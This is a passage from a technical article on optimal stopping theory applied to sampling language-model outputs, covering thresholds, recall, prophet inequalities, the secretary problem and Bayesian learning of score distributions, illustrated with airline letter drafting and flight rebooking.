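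The limit of one half applies to percentiles. When the scores themselves matter, the reduction in draws depends on the upper tail of the distribution. For the exponential distribution, 100 sequential draws replace about 152 fixed ones, a reduction of 34%. For the bell curve, the reduction is 36%. If the chance of exceeding a score x falls as 1/x³, which makes very high scores far more common than under a bell curve, 100 sequential draws replace only 136 fixed ones, a reduction of 26%.

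This is because best-of-N keeps drawing after it already has a good output. When scores cannot exceed 1, those later draws can add little. Exponential scores have no upper limit, and a later draw that beats the current best does so by 1 on average, however high the best already is. These occasional gains partly make up for the extra draws.

Pass/fail scores are the opposite extreme, because nothing can improve on a pass. Without a limit on attempts, the threshold rule always ends with a pass, which no fixed N can guarantee. If one attempt in fifty succeeds, a fixed N must be 228 to give a 99% chance of a pass. Stopping at the first pass, with a limit of 228, gives the same chance but takes 49.5 attempts on average, 78% fewer. Sequential stopping is therefore most useful on tasks with a trustworthy checker, and less useful on open-ended writing, where an exceptional draft might still turn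 up.

### What the calculation assumes

Weitzman notes that when the cost per draw varies at random, independently of everything else, the searcher can use its mean. The mean also works when drafts differ in length, even if longer ones tend to score higher, because the airline decides whether to generate a draft before it knows the draft's length or score. Predictable changes in cost, however, should change the threshold. If the next draft will be slow because the server is busy, its expected cost is higher than usual, so the threshold should be lower.

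The rule also assumes risk neutrality, meaning that only the average outcome matters. That suits an airline with thousands of letters a week, because its long and short searches even out, but it suits a customer whose letter takes 45 drafts less well. An upper limit on drafts prevents such long searches and lowers the average value only slightly.

Independence still rules out revising an earlier draft, and the formulas here don't cover a choice between generators with different prices.

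The assumption that the distribution is known is usually the first of these to fail, and Wan and colleagues treat it as what separates the classical problem from sampling from a language model. On the percentile scale, a cost of 0.005 gives a threshold of 0.90 for every request, but the airline still has to estimate which reward score that corresponds to for this letter.

Simulations by Jacobson and colleagues indicate how much of the saving is lost when the score distribution is unknown. At the quality of best-of-40, the theoretical maximum saving is 48.75% of the draws. Their method draws in at most two batches, which limits how much it can save. It saved 25.0% when given each score's true percentile, but 10.1% when it had to estimate how much a second batch would improve the result. Lack of information about the distribution therefore reduced the method's achievable saving by more than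 half.

Past draws also matter when the distribution is unknown. If the pass rate is known to be one in fifty, the 201st attempt is as worthwhile as the first, even after 200 failures in a row. But the same failures are strong evidence that the rate is lower if one in fifty was only a guess.

Setting the threshold too high lowers the net score more than setting it too low by the same amount. If scores are evenly spread and each draft subtracts 0.005, the best threshold is 0.90, which gives an average net score of 0.90. A threshold of 0.80 gives 0.875, and so does 0.95, although it is only half as far from the best threshold. A threshold of 0.99 requires 100 drafts on average and gives 0.495. If the model can't score above 0.85 on a particular letter, the airline will keep drafting forever with a threshold of 0.90. Anyone who has to fix a threshold in advance, with only a rough idea of the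 distribution, should set it slightly low and limit the number of drafts.

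## When earlier drafts are lost or can only be ranked

Losing earlier drafts changes the threshold only when the number of draws is limited. In that case, an airline that can't go back to an earlier draft should set a lower threshold from the start.

Deciding when to stop is also harder when the scorer can only compare drafts, not give them numerical scores. The 37% rule, the most famous result in optimal stopping, assumes that drafts can only be ranked and that earlier ones are lost. Most systems that sample from a language model have at most one of these limits.

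### When recall fails

Generated text is normally saved, so a system can return to an earlier draft. This recall fails when rejecting a draw destroys it, or when showing a draw commits the system to it. If an airline's live chat displays a reply while the model is still writing it, the airline has in effect accepted the first draft. If that draft promises a refund, the airline can send a correction, but the customer has already read the promise. An agent that cancels a passenger's seat to try for a better connection may find that someone else has bought the old seat. A partner airline may also hold a seat only until the agent asks for a different one.

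An agent can avoid some of these losses by writing out several plans and scoring them before carrying out any. It can also make its attempts on a copy of the booking system and apply only the best one to the real system. Both precautions take extra work, so it helps to know how much recall improves the final choice.

### Falling thresholds

Suppose an agent is looking for a replacement flight for a stranded passenger. It can request up to eight offers, one at a time, and each offer lapses when the agent requests the next. As with the compensation letter, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each request deducts 0.02 from the final score.

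The way to solve this is backward induction, which starts from the last offer. Let v(k) be the average net result when k requests remain. With one request left, the agent has to take whatever comes, so v(1) is the average score minus the cost, or 0.48. With more requests left, it should take an offer only if the offer beats what the rest of the search is worth:

v(k+1) = E[ max(V, v(k)) ] − c

So v(k) is also the threshold for an offer that has k more to follow. Hill illustrates the method with a die that a player may roll up to five times, collecting the number shown when they stop. The last roll averages 3.5, so with one roll left the player should stop on a 4, 5 or 6. That makes the last two rolls together worth 4.25, so with two left the player should stop only on a 5 or 6. Working back to the first roll gives the game an expected value of a little over 5.1, compared with 5.43 for a player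 who could keep the best of all five rolls.

For evenly spread scores, the formula becomes v(k+1) = (1 + v(k)²)/2 − c. The lecture slides *Optimal Stopping* cover the version without costs, known as the Cayley-Moser problem. Its values are 1/2, 5/8, 89/128 and so on. With five free draws, the value is 0.775, compared with an average of 0.833 for the best of five when the searcher keeps them all.

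| Offers still to come | Threshold, offers lapse, no cost | Threshold, offers lapse, cost 0.02 | Threshold, offers kept, cost 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.820 | 0.754 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.741 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.722 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.742 | 0.696 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.657 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.595 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.80 |
| 0 | take it | take it | take the best so far |

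The last column stays constant because an agent that keeps its offers risks only the 0.02 deducted for the next request. If the first offer scores 0.78, another request would improve on it by 0.024 on average, so the agent should continue. If the offer lapses, continuing means giving up a certain 0.78 for a search worth 0.754, so the agent should accept. Russo (2023) proves the same contrast in the course notes *Optimal Stopping* for a seller with a deadline who earns interest on the proceeds. The seller's threshold follows a recursion when offers lapse, but looking one offer ahead is enough when the seller keeps them.

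With up to eight requests, the agent nets 0.765 per passenger if offers lapse and 0.785 if it can keep them. Keeping offers therefore adds 0.02 per passenger, the same amount that each request subtracts. When offers lapse, the agent also stops sooner, after 3.3 requests on average instead of 4.2, and accepts offers that average 0.83 instead of 0.87.

The loss is relatively larger when requests are free and numerous. The best of n kept offers is on average 1/(n + 1) below a perfect score, and the shortfall with falling thresholds is nearly twice as large when n is large. With 100 free offers, the average score is 0.990 if all offers are kept and 0.981 with falling thresholds.

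Backward induction also works when one offer helps predict the next, which is common with prices. In another of Hill's examples, a company must buy energy on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. Monday's price is 100, and Tuesday's will be 110 or 90 with equal probability. If Tuesday's price is 110, Wednesday's will average 105, so the company should wait. If Tuesday's price is 90, Wednesday's will average 92.5, so the company should buy on Tuesday. By waiting on Monday, the company therefore pays 97.5 on average instead of 100.

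### Prophet inequalities

In the five-draw example, giving up recall reduces the value by 7%. Prophet inequalities bound this loss for any distribution. They compare the searcher with an imaginary prophet who sees all the scores in advance and takes the highest, which is also the score someone with free draws and full recall would get.

*Sample-Driven Optimal Stopping* (Correa, Cristi and colleagues, 2023) reviews the two main results. If the scores are non-negative and independent and the searcher knows the distribution of each draw, some stopping rule achieves at least half of the prophet's average, even when the distributions differ. If all draws come from one distribution, the guarantee rises to about 0.745 of the prophet's average, and neither guarantee can be improved.

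A single threshold is enough to guarantee the searcher, on average, at least half of the prophet's average score, M. The threshold t is set so that the highest score has an even chance of reaching it. The searcher accepts the first draw that reaches t, so half of the time they collect t plus the accepted draw's excess over t. The search is still running at any given draw with probability at least one half, so the searcher collects, on average, at least half of the draws' total excess over t. That total averages at least M − t, so the searcher's average is at least t/2 + (M − t)/2 = M/2.

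To see why no rule can guarantee more, suppose the first offer is always worth 1 and the second is worth 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The searcher averages 1 whichever they choose. The prophet takes the second offer when it is worth 100 and the first otherwise, averaging 1.99.

These guarantees cover the average result in the worst case and ignore the compute each draw takes. They also need a scale with a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every score moves the ratio closer to 1 without improving any answer, so the ratio means little for reward models, whose scores have an arbitrary zero. On the percentile scale, the guarantee is unnecessary because scores are evenly spread, and the falling thresholds then always get at least 92% of the prophet's average.

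Extra draws can make up for lost recall. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a searcher who must accept or reject each offer as it comes averages 0.836 with eight offers, slightly more than the 0.833 from keeping five and taking the best. In *The Competition Complexity of Prophet Inequalities*, Brustle, Correa and colleagues (2024) study how many copies of the whole sequence a searcher without recall needs to come within a fraction ε of the prophet's average on one copy. With a single threshold throughout, the number grows in proportion to log(1/ε) as ε shrinks. If the threshold can change from one copy to the next, the number grows far more slowly, in proportion to log log(1/ε). However, no finite number of extra draws closes the gap completely for every distribution, according to *Competition Complexity of Min-Prophet Inequalities* (2026).

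### The secretary rule

In the secretary problem, an agent sees n offers in random order and knows n. It can only rank each offer against those it has already seen, and it cannot return to an earlier one. Choosing any offer but the best of the n counts as a failure. *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) traces the problem to Martin Gardner's column in the February 1960 issue of *Scientific American*.

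Only a *record*, an offer better than all those before it, is worth accepting. A record at position j is the best of all n offers with probability j/n, which rises as the search goes on, while the chance of getting the best offer by waiting can only fall, because fewer offers remain. So once it is right to accept a record, it is right to accept any later one. The best rule is therefore to skip the first s offers, for some number s, and accept the next record.

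The overall best is equally likely to be at any position k. If it comes after the skipped offers, the searcher gets to it only if no earlier record has ended the search. That requires the best of the first k − 1 offers to be among the s skipped ones, which has probability s/(k − 1). Summing over the possible positions gives

P(success) = (1/n) × the sum, from k = s + 1 to n, of s/(k − 1)

When n is large, the chance of success is close to −x·ln x, where x = s/n is the share skipped. It is highest when x = 1/e, or about 37%, and the chance of success there is also 1/e. With eight offers, the best plan is to skip the first three, which succeeds 41% of the time.

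The rule can be used without knowing how the numbers arise. Hill describes how John Elton, later a mathematician, used it to make money while in the US Air Force. He asked fellow airmen to write any 100 numbers on slips of paper and bet that he could turn them over one at a time and stop at the highest. He collected ten dollars for each win and paid one for each loss, and he won more than a third of the games.

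### What changes the answer

**Known scores.** If the agent sees scores and knows their distribution, its best chance of getting the top offer rises to about 58%. A record at percentile x with m offers to come is the overall best with probability x^m, and the agent should accept it if this exceeds its chance of success from continuing. *On optimal stopping problems with full information and rank-dependent reward* (Goldenshluger and Malinovsky, 2026) gives the recursion for that chance. The agent should accept a record above 0.50 with one offer to come, and above 0.69 with two to come. Scores help more when either of the two best offers counts as a success, raising the chance from about 57% with ranks alone to about 80%.

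**A payoff that grows with quality.** Most users would be happy with the second-best flight of a hundred. Suppose the payoff is the percentile, and the agent learns only whether each new offer is a record. A record at position t averages t/(t + 1). If no record appears after the skipped offers, the agent is left with the last offer. Putting these together, skipping s offers gives an average percentile of

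1 − 1/(2(s + 1)) − s/(2n)

The first deduction is for seeing too few offers to recognize a good one, and the second is for the risk of ending up with the last one. Their sum is smallest when s is about √n − 1. With 100 offers, the agent should skip nine, which gives 0.905, compared with 0.80 for skipping 37.

If the customer may hang up at any moment, the agent doesn't know n, the number of offers. Hill and Ulrich Krengel found the best rule for when the agent knows only an upper limit on n. If the limit is five, the agent should take the first offer with probability 26/75 and otherwise follow a similar randomised rule. This guarantees about a 35% chance of finding the best offer, whatever n turns out to be. With a limit of 100, the guarantee is still about 20%.

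**A window of recall.** Some offers stay open for a while. In Ho and Krishnan (2018), in *A Secretary Problem with a Sliding Window for Recalling Candidates*, the searcher can choose any of the last K offers. They should never hurry, and should decide on the best offer so far only when it is about to leave the window. If the window covers at least half of a long sequence, the chance of getting the best offer is

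2 − K/n + ln(K/n)

The chance of choosing the best offer is 81% when the window covers half the offers and 96% when it covers three quarters. For eight offers and a window of four, the exact chance is 74%, compared with 41% with no window. So the best quote is much easier to get when a partner airline keeps its last few quotes open.

A lapsed offer may also be recoverable with some probability p, regardless of how long ago it lapsed. The agent can then look at all n offers and ask for the best one back. This succeeds with probability at least p, so it beats the secretary rule on a long sequence if p is above 37%.

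**Expected rank.** The searcher can also reasonably aim to minimize the average rank of the chosen offer, where the best has rank 1. Using ranks alone, the searcher can keep this average below 3.87 however many offers there are. Ho and Krishnan cite a result by Goldys that a window of two offers lowers the limit to 2.57.

Robbins' problem, which Herbert Robbins presented at a conference in 1990, is to find the stopping rule that gives the lowest average rank when the searcher also sees the scores. As the sequence gets longer, this lowest average rank approaches a limit that is still unknown but lies between 1.908 and about 2.33. An offer's final rank depends on how many earlier and later offers beat it, and the best decision therefore depends on every score so far. With a percentile payoff, an offer's value doesn't depend on the other offers, so the falling thresholds depend only on the number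 of offers left.

Goldenshluger and Malinovsky derived the form of the optimal rule, but it takes so much computation that they give values only up to ten offers, where the average rank is about 1.79. A simple rule comes close to the best known value for long sequences. As Brice, Bruss and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Algorithms for Robbins' Problem using Markov Decision Processes*, the rule accepts an offer when m offers remain if it is in the top 1.947/(m + 1.947) of the distribution. With seven remaining, that means the top 22%. Their method keeps only a few of the best earlier scores, and they found that two or three were nearly enough. Goldenshluger and Malinovsky tried a similar shortcut with three or five scores and got worse results than the simple rule. Their computation had to use a coarse grid of scores, which might explain the difference.

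**Past offers as a guide.** An agent that has rebooked passengers on the same route before can learn from past offers that it can no longer accept. *The Secretary Problem with Independent Sampling* (Correa, Cristi and colleagues, 2020) models this by putting each offer into a history with probability p and presenting the rest one at a time. As p rises from 0 towards 1, the highest achievable chance of choosing the best remaining offer rises from 37% to 58%, which is the highest achievable when the distribution of offers is known. The history also helps when an opponent chooses the order of the offers, since no rule can guarantee any chance of success in that case without it. If half of the offers are in the history, accepting the first new offer that beats the second-best old one succeeds at least a quarter of the time.

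The same applies to the average score. Correa and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that when the distribution is unknown, a searcher with no history can guarantee only 1/e of the prophet's average. A history as long as the upcoming sequence raises this to 0.671, close to the 0.745 possible when all scores come from a single known distribution.

### Why the 37% rule is wrong for stored drafts

An airline that allows 100 drafts of a letter could reject the first 37 and then send the first draft that beats them all. But in 37% of cases, the best of the 100 is among those 37. No later draft can then beat them, so the airline ends up sending the hundredth, which is no better than average, even though it still has the best one on file.

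The table shows how much each handicap costs when there are 100 draws and no cost per draw.

| What the searcher can do | Average percentile of the choice |
|---|---|
| Keep every draw and return the best | 0.990 |
| See scores, no recall, falling thresholds | 0.981 |
| See full ranks, no recall, lowest expected rank | at least 0.96 |
| See only records, no recall, skip 9 | 0.905 |
| See only records, no recall, skip 37 | 0.80 |

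Even a searcher who can't return to earlier drafts and can only rank them shouldn't skip the first 37 of 100 unless the second-best draft is worthless. The rule of skipping 37 also ignores the time and compute each draft takes, so it doesn't help decide whether to allow 10, 100 or 1,000 drafts.

An obvious fix is to keep the timing of the 37% rule but send the best draft on file when the search ends. This raises the average percentile to 0.985, using 74 drafts on average. The best of a fixed batch of 74 averages 0.987, so waiting for a record gives a slightly worse result than setting the number of drafts in advance.

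### Comparisons only, with every draft on file

This result is general, and it matters for language models because many judges only compare answers. Suppose the airline keeps every draft, pays c for each one (including the comparison with the best so far), and values the draft it sends by its percentile. The judge reports only which of two drafts is better, and is always right.

After n drafts, the airline knows their order from best to worst. The drafts are independent and come from the same distribution, so any set of n percentiles is equally likely to arrive in any order. The order is therefore no evidence of whether the percentiles are high or low. Whatever order the judge reports, the best of n drafts has an average percentile of n/(n + 1).

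Another draft raises that average by

(n + 1)/(n + 2) − n/(n + 1) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

This gain depends only on n, so the airline can work out when to stop before it generates anything. It should stop once the gain is no more than c, which happens at a whole number near

N = 1/√c − 1

At a cost of 0.02 this gives six drafts, and at 0.005 it gives 13.

A rule that uses comparisons between drafts to decide when to stop can't beat the best fixed number of drafts. If a rule makes K drafts, its average net result is the average of K/(K + 1) − c·K. This is a weighted average of the results for fixed numbers of drafts, so it can't exceed the best of them. Varying K actually makes the result worse, because each extra draft adds less than the one before. A rule that makes three drafts half of the time and nine the other half reaches an average percentile of 0.825, while always making six reaches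 0.857 with the same average number of drafts.

After n drafts, the chance that the next one will beat the best so far is 1/(n + 1), however the earlier drafts ranked. A run of drafts that fail to beat the best is therefore no reason to stop. Long runs become common simply because n is growing, so they are not further evidence that the best draft is excellent. After ten drafts, the best has an average percentile of 10/11 whether it came first or tenth.

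The result doesn't depend on the percentile scale. If the payoff is a score from some other distribution, the best fixed number changes, but the order of the drafts still gives no information about how high the scores are or, if ties are impossible, which distribution they come from. Comparisons alone therefore can't distinguish a letter on which the model does well from one on which every draft is poor.

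So the advantage of adaptive stopping comes from numerical scores. When scores are percentiles of a known distribution, the best fixed number of drafts nets about (1 − √c)², while the threshold rule nets 1 − √(2c). When c is small, these fall short of a perfect score by about 2√c and 1.4√c respectively, so using scores reduces the shortfall by about 30%.

A judge that compares drafts may still provide some numerical information. If it gives a confidence level for each comparison, the Bradley-Terry model converts that level into a gap between the drafts' scores. Frequent ties suggest that the drafts are similar and that another one will add little.

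The airline can also have the judge compare each draft with a fixed reference letter. If that letter is as good as the model's 90th-percentile draft, stopping at the first draft that beats it is the threshold rule for a cost of 0.005. The judge still only makes comparisons, but someone has to find out how the reference letter ranks among the model's drafts for that request.

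## Learning the score distribution while sampling

An airline that receives a new kind of letter doesn't know how the model's drafts will score until it generates some. Each draft is both a reply the airline could send and evidence about how later drafts will score. A score of 0.83 makes stopping more attractive, but it may also give the airline more reason to expect that a later draft could score 0.95.

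Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, studied this problem for a shopper who pays for each price quotation and can't return to an earlier shop. The shopper starts with a *prior*, beliefs about how likely each possible price distribution is, and updates it after each quotation using Bayes' rule. A shopper who is still learning has an acceptance set rather than a fixed cut-off, and this set may include a high price but exclude a lower one.

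### When a better score is a reason to continue

Suppose there are two kinds of letter. For kind A, every draft scores 0.5. For kind B, 90% of drafts score 0.6 and 10% score 1.0. Each draft deducts 0.02 from the final score, and the first one reveals which kind of letter the airline is writing. If it scores 0.5, more drafts would add nothing, so the airline should send it. If it scores 0.6, another draft has a one-in-ten chance of adding 0.4. That is an expected gain of 0.04, twice the deduction, so the airline should keep drafting until it gets a 1.0. The best rule therefore accepts a score of 0.5 but rejects the higher score of 0.6.

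No single threshold does this. A threshold above 0.5 never stops in world A, and a lower one accepts a score of 0.6 in world B. If the two worlds are equally likely, always sending the first draft nets 0.55 on average, compared with 0.64 for the rule that learns.

The same thing can happen when scores vary continuously. *Optimal Search, Learning and Implementation* (Gershkov and Moldovanu, 2011) gives an example in which a searcher sees at most two offers, at no cost, and can't go back to the first. There is a 20% chance that offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an 80% chance that they cluster near the top and average 0.92. The searcher should take the first offer if it is between 0.51 and 0.69 or above about 0.90. An offer of 0.6 suggests the even spread, so the next offer would average only 0.56. The searcher should reject an offer of 0.8 because it suggests the cluster near the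 top, and the next offer would average 0.84.

### Priors that keep the threshold

Rothschild proved that a threshold rule remains optimal if the prior is a Dirichlet distribution. This prior works like a set of imaginary earlier draws, to which the searcher adds each real one. Seeing a 0.6 therefore makes another 0.6 more likely and every other score, including a 1.0, less likely.

The threshold is easy to calculate if the airline keeps its drafts. Suppose its initial guess is that scores are evenly spread, and it gives this guess the weight of n₀ imaginary drafts. After n real drafts, it predicts that the next score will come from the initial guess with probability n₀/(n₀ + n) and will otherwise repeat a score already seen. A repeat can't beat the best so far, so the expected improvement is n₀/(n₀ + n) times what it would be under the initial guess alone. Setting this equal to c gives

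τₙ = 1 − √( 2c(1 + n/n₀) )

With c = 0.005 and n₀ = 10, the threshold falls slowly as drafts accumulate:

| Drafts made | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.895 |
| 5 | 0.878 |
| 10 | 0.859 |
| 30 | 0.800 |

If the airline knew that scores were evenly spread, the threshold would stay at 0.90. Here it falls because drafts below the threshold are evidence that high scores are rarer than the airline first assumed. Rothschild found that the set of scores a searcher will accept generally grows in this way, and that the number of searches is limited whatever the searcher sees. In this example, the threshold reaches zero after 990 drafts.

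*Optimal adaptive price search* (Rosenfield and Shapiro, 1981) gave the first general conditions for a threshold when earlier offers are lost. As Gershkov and Moldovanu restate these conditions for a seller, a higher past score must never make the searcher more pessimistic about the next score, nor too optimistic. After m draws, raising one past score by a small amount may raise the next draw's expected improvement over any level by at most 1/m of that amount, multiplied by the chance that the draw exceeds the level. The two-world example breaks the second condition because raising the first score by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6, raises the average of the next score by 0.14.

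Normally distributed scores with a known standard deviation and an unknown mean satisfy both conditions. If the prior has the weight of ν₀ draws, then after m draws, raising one past score by 0.1 raises the predicted mean by 0.1/(ν₀ + m), which is less than 0.1/m.

### Why recall becomes valuable

Recall adds nothing while the threshold stays constant, but when the threshold falls, a rejected draft can become acceptable. Suppose the first draft in the example above scores 0.88. The threshold is 0.895, so the airline continues. If the next four drafts are all worse, the threshold drops to 0.878, and the airline should send the first draft.

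Recall also affects whether exploring is worthwhile. Suppose an agent rebooking a passenger holds an offer worth 0.60 and could ask a second airline, at 0.02 per request. There is a 50% chance that this airline has good seats. If it does, each request has a 25% chance of producing an offer worth 1.0. All its other offers are worth 0.20.

If the first offer stays open, the agent should make up to five requests and return to the 0.60 if they all fail. This nets 0.67 on average. If the first offer lapses, the best plan for asking the second airline nets only 0.44, so the agent should take the 0.60 at once. Recall, the option to return to the first offer, is therefore worth about 0.07 to the passenger, which is more than the penalty for three requests.

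### When looking one draw ahead is enough

The Dirichlet threshold above is based only on the expected gain from one more draw. That is enough, as it is with a known distribution, because this expected gain can only fall as sampling continues.

Looking one draw ahead fails when a draw can reveal that further draws are worth more than expected. Suppose the airline has a standard reply worth 0.5 and thinks there is a 10% chance that a letter belongs to world B. One draft would improve on the standard reply by 0.014 on average, less than its cost of 0.02, so looking one draft ahead favours sending the standard reply. But the draft would also show which world the letter belongs to. In world A, the airline ends up with 0.48. In world B, it keeps drafting until a draft scores 1.0, and nets 0.80 on average. Making the first draft is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.512 on average, more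 than the 0.5 from sending the standard reply immediately.

For this letter, one draft is worth making if the chance of world B is above 6.25%. A rule that looks only one step ahead would require a chance above 14.3%, because it doesn't count the value of the information the draft provides.

### Bell-shaped scores with unknown mean and spread

Raw reward-model scores often look roughly bell-shaped, but their mean and standard deviation differ from prompt to prompt. In *Search in the Dark*, Baucells and Zorc (2025) solved the long-open problem of finding the best stopping rule for this case when earlier samples can still be chosen (recall). Wan and colleagues later based *BEACON* on that rule.

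The prior is a *normal-inverse-gamma* distribution, which describes beliefs about the mean and variance together. It has four settings: μ₀ is the initial guess of the mean, ν₀ is the number of imaginary draws behind that guess, and α₀ and β₀ do a similar job for the variance. As Wan and colleagues set out, after k draws with average V̄ the settings become

ν = ν₀ + k

μ = (ν₀μ₀ + k·V̄) / ν

α = α₀ + k/2

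β = β₀ + ½ · Σ(Vᵢ − V̄)² + k·ν₀·(V̄ − μ₀)² / (2ν)

The new mean is a weighted average of the initial guess and the observed average. The last term in β increases the estimated spread when those two disagree. The prediction for the next score is a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve with thicker tails, with 2α degrees of freedom, centre μ and scale

σ = √( β(ν + 1) / (αν) )

The tails are thicker because the true mean and spread are still uncertain, and they thin out as draws accumulate.

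If the airline has no prior information, μ is the average of the scores, and σ is their sample standard deviation multiplied by √(1 + 1/k). The airline then needs at least three draws, because after two the tails are so thick that the expected improvement is infinite. An informative prior can remove this minimum.

The rule uses the *standardised best score*, ẑ = (z − μ)/σ, where z is the best score so far. It continues as long as

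h(ẑ) > c/σ

The index h is the cost per draw at which stopping and continuing would be equally good if the predicted distribution had centre 0 and scale 1. It falls as ẑ rises and is higher when more draws remain. It doesn't depend on the prompt, so an operator can calculate a table of values once and reuse it.

With one draw left, h is the expected improvement in standardised units. After three draws with no prior information, it equals (√(ẑ² + 2) − ẑ)/2. The airline's drafts of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.83 have an average of 0.643 and a σ of 0.203, so ẑ is 0.92 and h is 0.384. The cost of 0.02 divided by σ is 0.098, which is less than h, so the airline should draw again. In the original units, the expected improvement is 0.384 × 0.203, or 0.078. When the airline knew that scores were evenly spread, the expected improvement was only 0.014, so stopping was right.

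Suppose the next two drafts score 0.60 and 0.55. The expected improvement falls to 0.029 after the fourth draft and 0.015 after the fifth. If only one more draft is allowed at that point, the airline should stop and send the third draft.

Experience with similar letters can shorten the search. Suppose past letters averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the airline gives this record the weight of five drafts. After the same first three drafts, the expected improvement from a fourth is 0.015 instead of 0.078, so with one draft left, the airline would stop.

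This rule has no fixed threshold in the original scores. Suppose the first two drafts score 0.50 and 0.52, the airline has no prior information, and it may make one more draft after the third. If the third scores 0.55, the expected improvement from another draft is 0.011 and the airline should stop. If the third scores 0.80, the expected improvement is 0.071 and the airline should make another draft, because the 0.80 suggests that scores vary far more than the first two implied. The decision changes from stopping to continuing when the third score is about 0.59. Baucells and Zorc show that the scores at which stopping is best may form one or two bounded intervals. Early in the search, there may be no such scores.

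Without prior information, adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes neither ẑ nor σ, so the arbitrary level of the scores no longer matters, though their units still do.

### When scores are not bell-shaped

The index policy is optimal only if scores follow a bell curve. More draws don't correct a wrong assumption about the shape, as two of the distributions from the known case show. Suppose the airline has learned the mean and standard deviation exactly but wrongly assumes a bell curve.

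If scores are exponential with a mean of 1 and each draft subtracts 0.01 from the payoff, the best threshold for accepting a draft is 4.61. Assuming a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 2.94, because it greatly underestimates how often very high scores occur. With this lower threshold, the airline stops after about 19 drafts on average instead of 100, and its average payoff is 3.75 instead of 4.61.

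Evenly spread scores cause the opposite error. At a cost of 0.005, the right threshold is 0.90, but the bell curve gives 0.997, which only about one draft in 350 reaches. The bell curve has no upper limit, so it predicts improvements that can't happen. The index policy therefore works poorly for percentiles and for any scale on which good drafts cluster near the maximum.

A few very bad drafts can also cause too much sampling. Three drafts scoring 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82 give an expected improvement of 0.009, so the airline stops with one draft left. If the first had scored 0.10, the expected improvement would be 0.23, even though a perfect score is only 0.18 above the best draft. The bell curve is symmetric, so a very low score also makes very high scores look more likely.

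Wan and colleagues found this pattern on some prompts, where most scores were high and a few were far lower. When a new score falls below the first percentile of the predicted distribution, they replace it with the current mean before updating. This doesn't change the best score, but the filter only starts with the fourth draw, so it would not have replaced the 0.10.

### Confidence bounds instead of a prior

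Kalayci and colleagues avoid the prior by calculating an upper confidence bound on the threshold and stopping when the best score so far reaches that bound. The bound falls towards the true threshold with more draws. They still have to assume that the scores come from a particular family of distributions, such as the exponential distributions, but they don't have to specify how likely each member is.

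A Bayesian rule makes extra draws only when the information could justify them under the prior. A confidence bound adds a safety margin, which can be wide, whether or not the information would change the decision. The version that Kalayci and colleagues analyse for exponential scores raises the estimated mean by 50% until there is enough data to justify a smaller increase, which takes about 350 draws at 90% confidence. If the observed mean is 1 and c is 0.01, the rule accepts only scores of at least 7.5 until then, although the true threshold is 4.61. But they also prove that the rule's average loss from not knowing the distribution is at most about the mean score, up to logarithmic factors. The proof counts only searches in which the confidence bounds hold.

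### Why no rule suits every distribution

Without some assumption about the distribution, no rule can keep its loss within a fixed limit. Suppose every draft so far has scored 0. A rule that never stops in this situation has unlimited loss if all drafts score 0. So suppose the rule has at least an even chance of stopping within m drafts. Under another distribution, one draft in 100m could have an enormous score while the rest score 0. Such a draft would appear within the first m attempts less than 1% of the time, so the rule would miss it in at least 49% of searches. A searcher who knew the distribution would continue until they found it. Since its score can be as large as we like, the rule's loss has no upper limit.

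Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 caps the loss, but the share of the best possible result that a rule can guarantee may still be tiny. In *Robust sequential search*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2021) study this share for a searcher who can still accept any earlier offer but whose payoff shrinks by a fixed percentage with each draw. A rule that always makes the same decision in the same situation can stop when much better offers would have followed, or continue when nothing better will ever come. Bayesian rules have this weakness because they don't randomise. In an earlier draft of the paper, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk show that the share such a rule can guarantee falls to zero as the fallback value does.

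Randomising the decision to stop helps. If the payoff shrinks by 10% per draw, stopping with a probability of about 9% after each draw guarantees at least a quarter of the best possible average payoff, whatever the score distribution. Learning from past scores can't improve on the best guarantee that random stopping gives, because any set of observed scores is compatible with almost any distribution.

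A guarantee of a quarter is weak for an airline that can build a prior from thousands of past letters. But the guarantee improves quickly with a decent fallback, and exceeds two thirds if the fallback is worth more than a sixth of the highest possible score. Passing a letter to staff meets that condition, since it is worth 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same 10% shrinkage, a rule that doesn't randomise can guarantee at most 44%.

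## Stopping algorithms for language models and what they save

Three published methods apply this theory to sampling a language model one draw at a time. All of them keep every draw and stop when another no longer seems worth the computation. To predict the next score, Kalayci and colleagues fit a curve to the better half of the scores, BEACON assumes a bell curve, and LAND uses a mixture of distributions learned from earlier prompts.

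### Fitting a curve to the better half of the scores

Only the upper end of the distribution affects the threshold, so the program by Kalayci and colleagues ignores the lower half of the scores. Once it has a minimum number of draws, it repeats these steps after each new one:

1. Raise e to the power of each score and find the median of the results, θ.
2. Average the amounts by which the results above θ exceed it. This average, μ, is the scale of an exponential curve that starts at θ.
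3. Calculate a margin, m = √(ln n · ln(1/δ) / n), where n is the number of draws and δ sets the confidence level. Multiply μ by 1 − m for a low estimate and by 1 + m for a high one.
4. Use the low estimate to find κ, the 99th-percentile benchmark for the acceptance rate, and the high estimate to predict the acceptance rates of future draws.
5. Solve the threshold equation for those predicted rates, and stop if the best draw's rate reaches the threshold.

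Suppose a prompt's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then θ is 1 and μ is about 1.8. Without the margins, κ is ln(1 + 1.8 × ln 100), or 2.23, close to the true 99th percentile of 2.33. A best draw of 1.9 has an acceptance rate of 0.84. Half of all draws land in the fitted part of the distribution, so one more draw would raise the acceptance rate by about 0.002 on average. The algorithm therefore stops if the cost per draw is 0.002 and continues if it is 0.001.

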